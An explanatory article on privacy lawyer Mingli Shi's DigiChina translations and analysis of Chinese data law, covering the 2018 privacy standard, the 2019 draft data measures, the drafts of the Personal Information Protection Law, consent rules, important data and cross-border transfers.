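# Mingli Shi's Translations and Analysis of Chinese Data and AI Regulation

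## Who Mingli Shi is and what DigiChina does

Mingli Shi is a privacy lawyer who has helped translate and explain China's rules on personal data for readers of English. She did this as a contributor to DigiChina, a project that translates and analyses Chinese documents on technology policy. The clearest example is Creemers, Shi and Dudley's *Translation* (2020) of the first draft of the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), which in its final form became China's first comprehensive law on personal data. The PIPL also covers decisions that software makes about people, such as charging two customers different prices for the same thing, so it is one of the areas where Chinese data law and AI regulation overlap.

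### Career

Shi trained in law in China and the United States. She holds an LL.B. from Shanghai International Studies University, where she majored in international commercial law, and has practised at a law firm in China. She also holds a J.D. from George Washington University, where, according to her DigiChina biography, she concentrated on information privacy, internet openness and telecommunications policy. The biography lists her as a Tech Exchange Fellow with the Ford Foundation and the Media Democracy Fund, two American grant-makers.

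The Sedona Conference, a US legal research institute, describes her work at the American chip company Qualcomm in its biography *Mingli Shi*. As a privacy attorney at Qualcomm, she dealt mainly with US, EU and Asian matters. She also holds professional certifications in American privacy law, European privacy law and privacy programme management. Neither biography is dated, so the order of the fellowship and the Qualcomm post is an inference. The Sedona biography mentions the "Stanford-New America DigiChina Project", a partnership that began in June 2019, so it was written after her first DigiChina work.

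### How DigiChina works

DigiChina began at New America, a think tank in Washington. Tai and Webster (2019) reported in *DigiChina Digest* that New America and Stanford University's new Cyber Policy Center agreed in June 2019 to run it together. The Leiden Asia Centre in the Netherlands was a partner in producing the digest. The project was later based at Stanford, with Graham Webster as editor-in-chief and Stanford students among the editors. Its subjects have widened. Its newsletter archive includes an April 2023 translation of China's draft rules on generative AI and a May 2025 discussion in which eight specialists consider Xi Jinping's remarks on AI to the Politburo.

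DigiChina usually publishes a full English translation with a short introduction on where the document came from and what it might change. Several people normally share the translating, and an editor reviews it. They often work fast. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, released a draft guideline on personal information on 30 November 2018, and DigiChina published it in English on 3 December. It published the final PIPL in English on 20 August 2021, the day the law passed.

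Translation speed matters most for a draft for comment, a proposed law or rule that the authorities publish for public response before they finish it. The comment period on the first PIPL draft closed on 19 November 2020, about four weeks after the English version came out. Foreign responses can have an effect. Tai and Webster noted that foreign lobbying and a US filing at the World Trade Organization had pushed China to reconsider parts of its 2017 drafts on sending data abroad. A company whose lawyers read no Chinese can hardly respond without a translation.

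Such a company may also have duties under the finished law. Article 3 of the PIPL draft extended the law to organisations outside China that offer products or services to people inside the country or analyse their behaviour. Governments also read DigiChina's translations. *In Their Own Words*, a page from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, links to many of them and describes the project as "of great use to the China research community". The institute also reposted DigiChina's English version of China's national plan for developing AI.

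An English translation of this kind has no legal force, and its readers depend on the translators' choice of words. The PIPL draft, for example, required 单独同意 from the individual for certain uses of data, such as passing it to a third party. Creemers and colleagues first translated this as "specific consent". On 5 January 2021, after consultations, DigiChina changed it throughout to "separate consent". European law requires all consent to be specific, meaning it must relate to a definite purpose. "Separate" points to a stricter requirement, a distinct act of agreement to this one use, apart from a general acceptance of the privacy policy. A business that read the earlier wording could reasonably have thought its European consent forms would be enough. A DigiChina essay of December 2020 on the same draft had also used "specific consent".

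Other choices were deliberate from the start. The Chinese drafters of the Personal Information Security Specification, a national privacy standard, supplied the English terms "personal data subject" and "personal data controller", both close to European usage. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) instead follows the plain meaning of the Chinese and uses "personal information" in place of "personal data". In the PIPL, the equivalent of the controller is the "personal information handler", the party that decides why and how to use the data. "Handling" can sound clumsy in English, but it leaves "processing" available for one of the narrower activities that handling covers. Article 4 of the draft defines handling to include collection, storage, use, processing, transmission and more.

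### The layers of Chinese rules

Reading these documents well depends in large part on knowing the legal rank of each one. A law, a ministry's measures and a national standard can contain similar-looking requirements about consent or security but have very different legal weight.

China's legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), passes laws, as does its Standing Committee, a smaller body that legislates between the full congress's annual meetings. The Standing Committee normally considers a bill three times. It released a first draft of the PIPL in October 2020 and a second in April 2021, then passed the final text that August. One detail differed from the forecast in DigiChina's *China’s Draft Privacy Law Both Builds On and Complicates Its Data Governance* (2020), the December essay just mentioned, which predicted that the full NPC would hold the final vote.

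Three laws form the core of the field. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun call them the "Three Fundamental Laws" in Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2024 Comparisons* (2024). The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, covers network security and includes early rules on personal information and on storing data inside China. The Data Security Law, in force since 1 September 2021, covers the security of all kinds of data and focuses mainly on national security and the public interest. The PIPL, in force since 1 November 2021, governs how companies and state bodies may use information about individuals, and what those individuals can demand of them. The legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and The Legal 500 gives 1 January 2026 as the date the changes took effect.

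Chinese law treats privacy (隐私) as a concept of its own, and DigiChina (2021) warns in an article on the final text of the PIPL that the law is not directly about it. The PIPL deals with the harm that individuals, society and national security suffer when someone abuses or mishandles personal information. English-language writers often call it a privacy law, which does no harm for most purposes.

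All three laws have the same rank, so none simply overrides the others where they overlap. They set principles and assign responsibilities but leave the specifics to the government. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, while ministries and other agencies issue rules below them, usually with "measures" or "provisions" in the title. These details can take years to arrive. For example, the Cybersecurity Law placed extra duties on operators of critical information infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would seriously harm the country. Regulations that filled in missing detail came only in August 2021, more than four years after the law took effect, and until then an operator could be under a legal duty without knowing exactly what it required.

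The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) writes and enforces most of the rules on data, online content and algorithms. The laws refer to it by a phrase that DigiChina translates as "the State cybersecurity and informatization department". Under Article 38 of the PIPL draft, that department would organise the security assessments that some companies must pass before they send personal information abroad. The CAC also has a coordinating role across government, drawn from a high-level commission on cybersecurity. It has always shared authority with other agencies. The police ministry runs an older system for protecting computer networks, the industry ministry oversees the testing of critical network equipment, and the market regulator has drafted rules against unfair pricing by algorithm. When the second PIPL draft came out in 2021, DigiChina's *China’s Draft Privacy Law Adds Platform Self-Governance,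 Solidifies CAC’s Role* still described a "continuing bureaucratic contest" among the agencies.

National standards have the lowest formal rank but contain much of the practical detail. The main standards body here is TC260, a technical committee on information security that answers jointly to the CAC and the national standards administration, according to Inside Privacy's *China's New Draft National Standards on Personal Information Protection*. TC260 issued the Personal Information Security Specification, which took effect in May 2018. Its drafting team had input from audit and standards organisations, major universities, large internet companies and research units of government ministries, so some of the companies that would have to follow the standard helped write it. The "T" in its official code, GB/T 35273-2017, marks it as a recommended standard, so departing from it does not in itself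 break the law. Regulators nevertheless began to use the Specification as a reference in enforcement within months, which made it risky for companies to treat it as optional.

### Works that carry her name

The police ministry's 2018 draft guideline is the only document that Shi demonstrably both translated and analysed. It was a non-binding text on management routines and technical safeguards for internet companies. In their foreword, *Public Security Ministry Aligns With Chinese Data Protection Regime in Draft Rules*, Sacks, Shi and Triolo (2018) argued that the draft mattered because of who had issued it. The ministry had long experience in cybersecurity but had stayed largely out of personal information protection, where TC260 and the CAC had taken the lead. It was now entering that field with a draft that was consistent with TC260's work. Sacks and colleagues thought this might help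 the ministry keep a planned update of its network-protection system consistent with the newer standards.

Part of their evidence was that the draft guideline cites the Specification as an "indispensable" reference. That word is weaker evidence than they thought, because it comes from a stock sentence that introduces the references in Chinese standards. The Specification has the same sentence above its own list, whose only entry is a glossary of technical terms. The guideline's definitions support their reading better. The ministry's drafters used the Specification's definitions of personal information, the person it concerns and deletion, and cited the clause each time. Agencies that share definitions can still fight over who enforces them, but a company at least has one definition of personal information.

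Sacks and colleagues also noticed several obvious drafting errors, which the translators had left in place and marked, and suggested that the text might be further from its final form than some other drafts. But the ministry released the final version on 19 April 2019, less than five months after the draft, according to the international law firm Covington.

These are the works for which Shi has a confirmed credit:

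| Date | Kind | Work | Shared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2018 | Translation | Internet Personal Information Security Protection Guideline (draft for comment) | Rogier Creemers, Cindy L., Samm Sacks |
| 3 December 2018 | Analysis | Foreword to the same guideline | Samm Sacks, Paul Triolo |
| 21 October 2020, revised 5 January 2021 | Translation | Personal Information Protection Law (first draft) | Rogier Creemers, Lauren Dudley; edited by Graham Webster |

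All three are joint works, and the credits do not show who did what. Nobody outside the teams can tell which articles of the PIPL draft Shi translated, whether she had any part in the later change to "separate consent", or which arguments in the foreword came from her.

The list is probably also incomplete. The Sedona Conference describes her as a "frequent contributor" to DigiChina, which suggests more than two translations and a foreword. Several other DigiChina works are in her field, including the translation of the Specification, the May 2019 translation of the CAC's draft Data Security Management Measures, and the article on the final PIPL. She may well have worked on some of them, but without a confirmed credit it is safer to attribute them to DigiChina as a whole. The same applies to the December 2020 essay on the PIPL draft. Its single author thanks Webster for comments and editing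 and presents the views as personal. The subject and date would fit Shi, who had just helped translate the draft, but they would also fit other contributors. Alexa Lee wrote the companion essay published three weeks later, *Personal Data, Global Effects* (Lee 2021).

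## The 2018 privacy standard and the 2019 draft data rules

The police ministry's guideline took several definitions from the Personal Information Security Specification. DigiChina published an English version of that standard two months later, on 8 February 2019, but did not name the translators. The translated guideline and its foreword therefore remain the only confirmed joint work of Shi and Samm Sacks.

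In the foreword, Sacks and colleagues called the Specification "pivotal" and saw it as more concerned with individual rights, such as consent to data collection, than the guideline was. Sacks also studied the standard without Shi at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. She drew on contact with the standard's lead drafter, Hong Yanqing, for CSIS's *China’s Emerging Data Privacy System and GDPR*. The drafters modelled the standard on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. But they wanted rules that were easier on business, partly to avoid holding back AI, as Sacks, Lu Xiaomeng and Li Manyi explained in CSIS's *What the Facebook Scandal Means in a Land without Facebook* (2018).

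### How the Specification works

The Specification has two levels of consent. Before collecting ordinary personal information, a company must tell people what each function of its product collects and why, and get their "authorized consent". "Explicit consent" requires a written statement or a deliberate action, such as ticking a box or clicking "agree". Companies need it to collect sensitive information, defined as information that could cause harm if leaked or misused, such as bank account numbers, health information and location data. They also need it to publish personal information or to use it for a purpose not reasonably connected with the original one.

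A definition of sensitivity based on harm is hard to apply because, as Sacks, Lu and Li pointed out, a company often cannot judge how much damage a leak would do until one happens. They also found health and biometric information listed as examples of both sensitive and ordinary information.

A company can collect and use information without consent in eleven situations:

- matters directly related to national security or defence
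- public safety, public health or a significant public interest
- criminal investigation, prosecution, trial or the enforcement of judgments
- protecting someone's life, property or other major interests when consent is hard to get
- information that the person has made public
- information from lawful public sources, such as news reports
- signing or performing a contract at the person's request
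- keeping a product or service running safely, for example by finding faults
- lawful news reporting by a news agency
- public-interest research by an academic institute, if it removes identifying details from the results it releases
- other situations set out in laws and regulations

Under the GDPR, consent is one of six legal grounds, and a company can often rely on its own "legitimate interests" instead. The Specification has no general exception of that kind, and only the first six of its exceptions apply to sharing or publishing information. So a shop may not need consent to use a customer's address for an order, but it needs consent before giving the address to another company that will use it independently.

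Under the rules on core and additional functions, a company must say which sensitive information its core service needs, then let the user accept or refuse each additional function separately. If the user refuses one, the company can withhold that function, but it cannot withdraw the core service or make it worse. For example, a navigation app without access to a user's contacts could leave the user's friends off the map, but it would still have to give directions.

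Deciding what counts as core is difficult. Sacks, Lu and Li cite Che Ning of the Agricultural Bank of China, who said the distinction was getting harder to draw in banking. Mobile payment, for example, had changed from an additional function to a core one within a couple of years. Companies also have an interest in calling as much as possible core. The standard's appendices give practical guidance, including a template for seeking consent that government agencies developed in a pilot with companies such as the e-commerce group Alibaba and the online map service AutoNavi. DigiChina left the appendices out of its translation.

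Every company must also make a person and a department responsible for protecting personal information. It needs an in-house officer and department if handling such information is its main business and it has more than 200 employees. The same applies to any company that handles the information of more than 500,000 people, or expects to within a year, and an app company with ten employees can easily pass that number.

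### Why a voluntary standard became the centrepiece

DigiChina's introduction describes the Cybersecurity Law as the most authoritative law on personal information at the time, but calls the Specification the "effective centerpiece" of the emerging system. The law set out broad duties, and the Specification gave companies detailed instructions. As the law firm Hunton explained, agencies could not use the Specification as a direct basis for enforcement. A regulator would therefore take its authority from the law and use the standard to judge a company's conduct. The National Law Review advised multinational companies to review their practices in China because the standard could affect enforcement.

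In 2018 there was still no agreement on whether companies had to follow the standard. Sacks, Lu and Li expected it to become mandatory in practice, and regulators' early use of it in enforcement supports their view. There were also few competing rules, because China did not yet have a full personal information law. The three thought such a law would probably take several years, if it came at all, and the PIPL took effect three and a half years later.

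The Specification did much less to limit the state. Sacks, Lu and Li described a separate set of rules, including the Counterterrorism Law and the Cybersecurity Law, that expanded government access to personal data even as companies faced tighter limits. They therefore preferred the term "personal information protection" to "data privacy" for the Chinese system.

The drafters began revising the standard within months of its taking effect, to close loopholes that they believed allowed excessive data collection. They produced three sets of amendments in 2019 and received more than 400 public comments on the second, according to Hunton. The revised version took effect on 1 October 2020, according to China Justice Observer's *Information Security Technology—Personal Information Security Specification (2020)*. It kept the division between functions, now called basic and extended, and *Before and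 after China's new Data Laws* (2023) notes that it includes mock-ups of consent screens. By May 2025, another update had been scheduled, according to Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025).

### Important data

On 28 May 2019 the CAC released its draft Data Security Management Measures, which would have turned parts of the Specification into binding rules. Article 11 would have barred companies from withholding core functions from users who refused to give additional information, and Article 13 would have barred charging those users more. The penalties included closing a company's website and revoking its business licence. The draft also covered algorithmic recommendations and machine-written text.

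The Measures applied to all kinds of data, so the translators' choice of "PI subject" and "PI controller" for the Specification is more useful. The standard's own English terms had used "data" for 信息 (information), although Chinese has a separate word for data, 数据. DigiChina had also used "personal data subject" in the police guideline two months before. Translating the two words differently helps English readers see that a rule on "data" may have nothing to do with individuals.

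Article 38 of the 2019 draft defined "important data", a term that the Cybersecurity Law used without defining and that Tai and Webster called "long-murky". The draft defined it as data that, if disclosed, could have a direct effect on the security of the country or its economy, on the stability of society, or on people's health and safety. Its examples included unpublished government information and large-scale data on population, genetic health, geography or mineral resources. The definition generally excluded personal information and companies' records of their own production and management.

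Under Article 15 of the 2019 draft, a company that collected important data or sensitive personal information for business would have to file a description with the local CAC office, covering the purpose, scale, type and retention period, among other things, but not the data itself. Article 28 was much stricter, requiring a company to assess the risks and get approval from its industry regulator before publishing, sharing, trading or exporting important data. If it was unclear who that regulator was, the company would need approval from the provincial CAC office.

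DigiChina's English version of Article 28 refers to "publicly sharing" important data, but the Chinese text printed with a later copy has only 共享, "sharing". A private exchange between two companies would therefore need approval under the Chinese wording but could appear exempt in English.

The CAC never finalised the Measures, but the category of important data moved into the Data Security Law. Article 19 of the 2020 draft law would have graded data by its economic and social importance and by the harm its misuse could cause. Regional governments and industry regulators would each have listed the important data in their own area. DigiChina noted in its introduction to the draft that this would spread responsibility for the category widely. The final law assigned a national body to coordinate the lists and added a stricter class of "core data" for matters such as national security and the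 lifelines of the economy. Graham Webster translated the final law, according to the notes to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Evolving Data Governance Regime* (2022). Shi has no confirmed credit on either version.

Two later documents supply much of the missing detail. GB/T 43697-2024, a national standard on classification that took effect in October 2024, sorts data into core, important and general grades. Under the State Council's Network Data Security Management Regulations, which have applied since 1 January 2025, a company identifies and reports data that may be important, and the regulator confirms the classification by notifying the company or publishing it. The CAC had already eased the uncertainty for exporters in March 2024. A company deciding whether an export requires a security assessment need not treat its data as important unless a regulator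 has notified it or publicly announced that the data is important.

The present duties are lighter than Article 28 in one respect, because a company must generally assess the risks itself before giving important data to another company inside China, but it does not need approval for every transfer. Exports still require a CAC security assessment. Companies handling important data must also assess their risks every year and report the results to the authorities.

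### How a mapping company would sort its data

Suppose a company runs a navigation app, supplies maps to carmakers and sells traffic forecasts. It would first set aside any survey data that counts as a state secret, which separate rules cover. The rest might be sorted like this:

| Data | Under the 2018 standard and 2019 draft | Under the rules in force since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Location that stays on the user's phone | Not collected by the company | Probably still outside the company's control |
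| One user's journeys, stored on its servers | Sensitive personal information: explicit consent and an Article 15 filing | Sensitive personal information under the PIPL, but not normally important data |
| Payroll and office records | Generally not important data | General data, with PIPL duties for staff details |
| Detailed terrain data for a whole province | Probably important data: filing, and approval before sharing or export | Important data if the regulator has listed it or notified the company |
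| Car traffic around a military zone | Probably important data, as geography | Important data under the 2021 rules on car data |

The first row comes from an example in the Specification. If offline navigation software uses a person's location on the device and never sends it to the provider, the provider has not collected it. A provider can avoid many duties by designing its product this way.

Journey records become harder to classify as they accumulate. The records of 20 million users are personal information, which the 2019 definition of important data generally excluded, but they are also large-scale population data, which it included. Under the 2025 regulations, a company with personal information on more than 10 million people must take on some of the duties of an important-data handler, including appointing a security officer, even if it holds no important data. The 2021 car rules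 treat personal information on more than 100,000 people as important data. A company's in-car map records could therefore be important data while similar records from its phone app remained ordinary personal information.

### Cybersecurity review

Some companies also face cybersecurity review, a national security check under the Cybersecurity Law. It originally applied when an operator of critical information infrastructure bought network products or services that might affect national security. Interim rules from May 2017 created a review that people called a "black box" because it left vendors with what Tai and Webster describe as "great uncertainty about what would pass muster".

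The CAC published a replacement draft on 21 May 2019, a week before the data Measures. It was more specific about what reviewers would consider, including whether a foreign government funded or controlled the supplier. Tai and Webster thought this could affect suppliers subject to US restrictions on sales to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. The final rules, in force from June 2020, dropped that wording. Reviewers instead consider whether political, diplomatic or trade disputes could interrupt supply, so an American company could still be a concern if the US government might order it to stop selling.

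The scope widened after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York in June 2021. The CAC opened a review of Didi within days and proposed new rules in July. Since 15 February 2022, an online platform with personal information on more than one million users has had to apply for review before listing abroad. The mapping company would probably reach that number long before any regulator classed its data as important. Creemers and Webster translated these revised rules, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission.

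The current rules set an initial review period of 30 working days, which the authorities can extend by 15. Disputed cases go to a special review, which normally takes up to 90 working days more. Companies may still learn little about the reasons for a decision. In May 2023 the CAC announced that products from Micron, an American memory chip maker, had failed a review, and told operators of critical information infrastructure to stop buying them. It cited serious security problems but did not publish the technical findings.

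## The 2020 draft of the Personal Information Protection Law

The 2018 standard and the 2019 draft measures covered personal information protection, on which China had no comprehensive law. The October 2020 draft of the PIPL began to fill that gap. DigiChina based its later English versions on the translation by Creemers, Shi and Dudley.

DigiChina revised the translation for the second draft, and Creemers and Webster revised it again for the final law. Much of the English version of the PIPL that foreign lawyers read therefore comes from the first team. That team also made a poor word choice in Article 43, which let China take "retaliatory measures" against countries that discriminate against it over personal information. The phrase was still there when the translation of the final law was first posted. Creemers and colleagues changed it to "reciprocal" two days later, after comments from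 Jamie Horsley, a specialist in Chinese law. Shi also sent in a correction after noticing in September 2021 that the definition of a personal information handler no longer included the words "and handling methods".

### "Handler" and "separate consent"

The definition of a handler matters because most of the law's duties fall on handlers. European law distinguishes the controller from the processor, which works on the controller's instructions. The Chinese word 处理者 looks like "processor", and Chinese writers had used it in that sense. But the PIPL gives the 处理者 the controller's role and uses "entrusted party" for the processor's role. Lee explained that DigiChina chose "handler" to avoid confusion between the two.

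If the English text says "processor", a cloud company that only stores an employer's staff files could think it has to notify the staff and get their consent, though those duties belong to the employer. The risk remains because, as Latham & Watkins' *China Clarifies Privacy and Data Security Requirements* (2025) points out, unofficial translations still use both words. The law firm itself writes "PI processor".

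The draft required separate consent in five situations: giving personal information to a third party, publishing it, using images from cameras in public places for anything other than public security, handling sensitive information on the basis of consent, and sending information abroad. Neither the draft nor the final law defined "separate consent". The Network Data Security Management Regulations first defined it in 2025. According to Latham & Watkins, it means specific and clear consent to a specific use, which the firm compares to explicit consent in European law. The definition therefore includes the word "specific", which DigiChina had dropped in January 2021.

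### Shi's essay of December 2020

The essay of 14 December 2020, "China's Draft Privacy Law Both Builds On and Complicates Its Data Governance", appeared without a byline, but DigiChina names Shi as the author in its guide to the PIPL. The guide also credits her with two other works. One is a February 2019 timeline of Chinese data governance, written with Webster and Samm Sacks, her earlier collaborator on the police guideline. The other is a 2021 interview that she and Yehan Huang, a student editor, did with Zhou Hanhua, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences.

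Shi argued that China was willing to absorb global privacy norms but had trouble fitting its own laws together. The draft shared much with privacy laws elsewhere, including notice and consent, individual rights, and duties for companies. The State Council had commissioned research on a privacy law in 2003, and Zhou's team studied the laws of the EU, the United States, Japan and others before producing an earlier draft in 2005.

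That draft never reached the legislature. In DigiChina's *Top Scholar Zhou Hanhua Illuminates 15+ Years of History* (2021), Zhou gave two reasons. A government reorganisation in 2008 moved the work from a State Council office to a bureau inside a ministry, where it had less momentum. Before about 2010, misuse of personal data was also not a big enough problem to force action.

By 2020 the new law had to fit around several others. The Cybersecurity Law had a chapter on personal information, as did the Civil Code, which China passed in May 2020, and a draft Data Security Law was also on the way. Shi thought that China had less legislative capacity in this field than the EU. She also saw the government struggling to reconcile its instinct for control with public anger over data abuse and its own hopes for the digital economy.

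### A firm with hundreds of vendors

Shi's main example was a large company that shares personal data, including data on its staff, with hundreds of vendors. A company with 5,000 employees might have 300 vendors, including a payroll company, an insurer and a firm that checks job applicants' backgrounds. Article 13 of the draft let a company handle personal information without consent for several purposes, such as fulfilling a contract with the person, which would cover paying salaries. But Article 24 required the company to get each person's separate consent before giving their information to a third party. If every vendor received data on every employee, the company would need 1.5 million consents, and any employee could refuse.

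Shi's DigiChina essay explains that deleting the consent requirement from Article 24 would not have solved the problem, because Article 42 of the Cybersecurity Law also barred "network operators" from giving personal information to others without consent. That term covers almost every business in China that uses a network.

The example may overstate how many vendors the draft's consent requirement covered. Under Article 22, a company could entrust work to another party if it signed a contract with that party and supervised it. The article did not mention the individual's consent. A payroll company that only follows instructions would fit this description. But the draft left open whether an entrusted party was also a "third party" under Article 24, so a cautious lawyer might have asked for consent anyway.

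The legislature fixed part of this. It changed "third parties" to "others" in the second draft and to "other personal information handlers" in the final law. The rule no longer covers the payroll company, which does not decide how to use the data, but it probably covers the insurer. The second draft also added a sentence to Article 13 stating that consent is not required when another ground applies, and the final law added a ground for managing staff under lawful labour rules and collective contracts.

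But the final law is worse than the first draft on separate consent for sensitive information. The first draft required it only where the company was relying on consent, and Article 29 of the final law drops that condition. Bank account details are sensitive information, so an employer that relies on Article 13 to pay salaries may still seem to need separate consent under Article 29. One way to reconcile the two articles is to read Article 29 as applying only when consent is the legal ground, but the text does not include that limit.

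Advice to employers is still cautious. The PIPL has no test for when handling personal information is "necessary" to manage staff, so Chambers' *Employment 2025* (2025) suggests employers try to get consent anyway. SHRM, an American association for human resources managers, tells companies to get written authorisation before using an outside firm for recruitment or background checks.

The conflict with the Cybersecurity Law lasted longer. That law stayed unchanged until 1 January 2026, according to Library of Congress' *China* (2026). During the revision, some legislators asked for a better fit with the Civil Code and the PIPL. The resulting new paragraph, translated in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025), requires network operators to comply with all three laws, but this does little to help where the laws differ. The legislature renumbered the old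 Article 42 as Article 44 without rewording it. Article 24 of the amended law still requires providers to get users' consent if a product collects their information, as CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) shows.

A change to the penalties may matter more in practice. For breaches of these consent rules, the amended law refers regulators to other "relevant laws and administrative regulations", presumably chiefly the PIPL. A company that shares data lawfully under the PIPL is therefore unlikely to be fined under the older rule.

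### Conflicts with the Civil Code

Shi described the draft's relationship with the Civil Code as another puzzle. The Code treats the protection of personal information as a civil right, so people can sue over it, while the draft relied mostly on regulators. She found several mismatches, and the final law removed some of them:

| Issue | Civil Code | First PIPL draft | Final PIPL |
|---|---|---|---|
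| Information already lawfully public | Generally free to use | Use had to fit the purpose of the original publication | Reasonable use allowed unless the person refuses; consent needed if the effect on the person is major |
| Lawsuits by individuals | Allowed | Compensation possible, but the link to the Code was vague | People can sue if a handler rejects a request, and a handler pays for harm unless it proves it was not at fault |
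| Special categories | "Private information" | "Sensitive personal information" | Still "sensitive personal information" |
| Definition of personal information | Narrower | Broader | Still broader |

The first two conflicts have largely disappeared. The third can still cause problems because the categories only partly overlap. The PIPL treats a bank account number as sensitive, but its list of sensitive information does not include love affairs, which people tend to want to keep private.

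When Huang and Shi asked Zhou about conflicts between the laws, he too said that the Civil Code's "personality rights" did not quite match the rights in the PIPL draft, but he was less concerned about it than Shi. He told DigiChina that conflicts become more likely as any country passes more laws, and that the Civil Code's drafters had already removed some by aligning their terms with other legislation. He expected the remaining conflicts to provide "rich material for legal researchers like me".

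### Sending data abroad

For most companies, the PIPL draft was less strict about data exports than the CAC's previous proposal. That proposal, from June 2019, would have required every network operator to pass a security assessment before sending personal information out of China. According to DigiChina's English translation, a company would have had to apply to the provincial CAC office, submit a separate application for each foreign recipient, and repeat the process every two years or whenever the purpose or type of data changed.

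This went well beyond the Cybersecurity Law, which restricted data exports only by operators of critical information infrastructure. Companies had lobbied against the same overreach in 2017. Sacks and Webster (DigiChina, 2019) concluded that the new draft did not incorporate a core point of that lobbying.

Article 38 of the PIPL draft let companies export personal information if they passed a CAC security assessment, got certification from a specialised body, signed a contract with the foreign recipient, or used another route that the law or the CAC allowed. Article 39 also required them to notify each person and get separate consent. Article 40 required operators of critical infrastructure, and any handler with more personal information than a limit the CAC would set, to store that information in China and pass the security assessment before exporting it. Shi saw this as a move towards making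 local storage the default for these companies.

The remaining articles concerned foreign governments and foreign companies. Article 41 required official approval before a company sent data abroad to help a foreign court or law enforcement agency. Article 42 let the CAC blacklist foreign organisations that harmed Chinese citizens' rights or national security, and Article 43 allowed countermeasures against other countries. Shi noted that some people found these provisions alarming, but she doubted regulators were ready to use them. Regulators would need, for instance, a workable review system and a way to resist the CLOUD Act, an American law that can require US companies to hand over data they hold abroad.

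The legislature kept this structure and tightened parts of it. Companies that use the contract route must follow the CAC's standard contract, and every exporter must take steps to ensure that the recipient protects the data to the PIPL's standard. The final law also explicitly bars handlers from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without approval. DigiChina reported that the second draft had added fines of up to 1 million yuan for doing so. The legislature also loosened the rules by allowing exports to follow the terms of treaties China has signed.

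The CAC later relaxed the rules for routine transfers. Since March 2024, companies have not needed any of the three main procedures to export personal data when the export is necessary to perform a contract with the person, such as booking a hotel or sending a parcel. Mondaq describes a similar exemption for employee data needed to manage staff across borders. Latham & Watkins describes another for companies that have exported the data of fewer than 100,000 people since the start of the year. The 2025 regulations added an exemption for transfers necessary to fulfil statutory duties. Latham & Watkins was unsure whether that includes duties under foreign law, such as the disclosures a Chinese company must make when it lists abroad.

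Suppose the company with 5,000 employees has its headquarters in the United States and sends staff records there. The 2019 proposal would have required a government assessment every two years, while the 2020 draft would have required the company to use one of the Article 38 routes and get separate consent from all 5,000 employees. It can now skip the procedures if the transfer is truly necessary for managing its staff, though it must still tell employees who will receive their data and why.

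Four years after the PIPL passed, the CAC proposed stricter rules for large platforms, typically those with more than 50 million registered users or 10 million monthly users. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China drafts rule requiring big tech to store personal data*, these platforms would have to keep personal information from their Chinese operations in data centres inside China, each run by a Chinese national without permanent residency abroad. They could still export this information under the existing rules. The proposal goes further in the direction Shi described, while the 2024 exemptions moved the other way for ordinary businesses.

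### How the forecasts turned out

Shi expected the law to pass by 2023, "possibly very soon". It passed eight months later. The forecast was fairly safe, since the law was on the legislature's five-year plan and its annual plans for 2019, 2020 and 2021, according to NPC Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*. She was also right that two more rounds of review would normally follow. She wrongly expected the full National People's Congress to vote on the law, but this made little practical difference, because the Standing Committee passed it, as it had the Cybersecurity Law.

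Her view of enforcement is harder to test. She wrote that regulators had rarely enforced the older industry-specific privacy rules and had enforced the Cybersecurity Law selectively, and she expected much to depend on later rules and official discretion. Zhou described similar weaknesses in Chinese law enforcement generally, including a lack of resources, inaction and abuse of power, although he thought agencies had achieved good results on personal information. Regulators have since investigated and fined companies under the PIPL, according to SHRM, but that doesn't show whether they apply the law evenly.

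### Other readings of the law

Lee's companion essay focused more on national security. She called the draft a "third way" between the American approach, which has different rules for different industries, and the GDPR, which protects fundamental rights across all industries. She thought the draft differed most from the GDPR in its security provisions, such as local storage and the blacklist. She also pointed out that China would have no independent data protection authority, only the CAC.

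Lee and Shi agreed about the state of the legislation. Lee also found a lack of harmonisation and "limited legislative capacity", and expected separate consent to be a heavy burden. They differed mainly in emphasis, since Shi discussed the security provisions too. Zhou was sceptical of any wholly distinct "China model". He told Huang and Shi that the draft had Chinese characteristics, especially in enforcement and data exports, but that countries with common problems would naturally adopt similar rules.

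Shi wrote little about the government's own use of personal data, which Horsley examined in DigiChina's *How will China's Privacy Law Apply to the Chinese State?* (2021). The draft covered "state organs", which include courts, legislatures and military commissions as well as government departments. They could handle personal information only within their legal powers and as far as their duties required. They also had to notify people and get their consent, unless the law required secrecy or doing so would impede their work. That exception could cover most policing and national security work.

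Horsley doubted that people could enforce these limits. The draft relied mainly on an agency's superiors to correct the agency and discipline its officials. Individuals could probably sue government departments, but such cases seldom succeed, and it was doubtful that they could sue a court or a legislature. She called the provisions "largely aspirational", but saw them as a foundation for stronger rules. Shi held a similar view of the whole draft, that its broad language would mean little until regulators had the rules and the capacity to apply it.

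The second draft dropped an article that restricted state organs from publishing personal information or passing it to others, and the final law no longer mentions consent in its main rule for state organs. DigiChina suggested that the drafters presumed state organs would always be carrying out statutory duties, which do not require consent. But the final law gave people an explicit right to sue when a handler rejects their request, and DigiChina thought this should cover government handlers.

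In *Authoritarian Privacy* (2024), the Georgetown law professor Mark Jia asks why a government that runs a huge surveillance system would pass privacy laws. Three common explanations are that China wants to build trust in its digital economy, gain influence abroad and protect national security. Jia accepts that each played a part but thinks that even together they leave much unexplained, and he sees public anger as the main factor. Chinese life moved online very quickly, a black market in personal data grew, and a series of scandals made privacy a political problem. By punishing data thieves, companies and careless local governments, the central leadership could present itself as the protector of people's privacy and soften criticism of its own surveillance.

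Zhou's account of the law's origins supports part of this. He recalled Xu Yuyu, a student from a poor family whose death shocked the country. She died soon after losing her university tuition money to fraudsters who had misused her personal information. Shi also listed public grievances among the pressures on the government, but she treated them as one of several concerns lawmakers had to balance, whereas Jia sees them as central to why the law exists.

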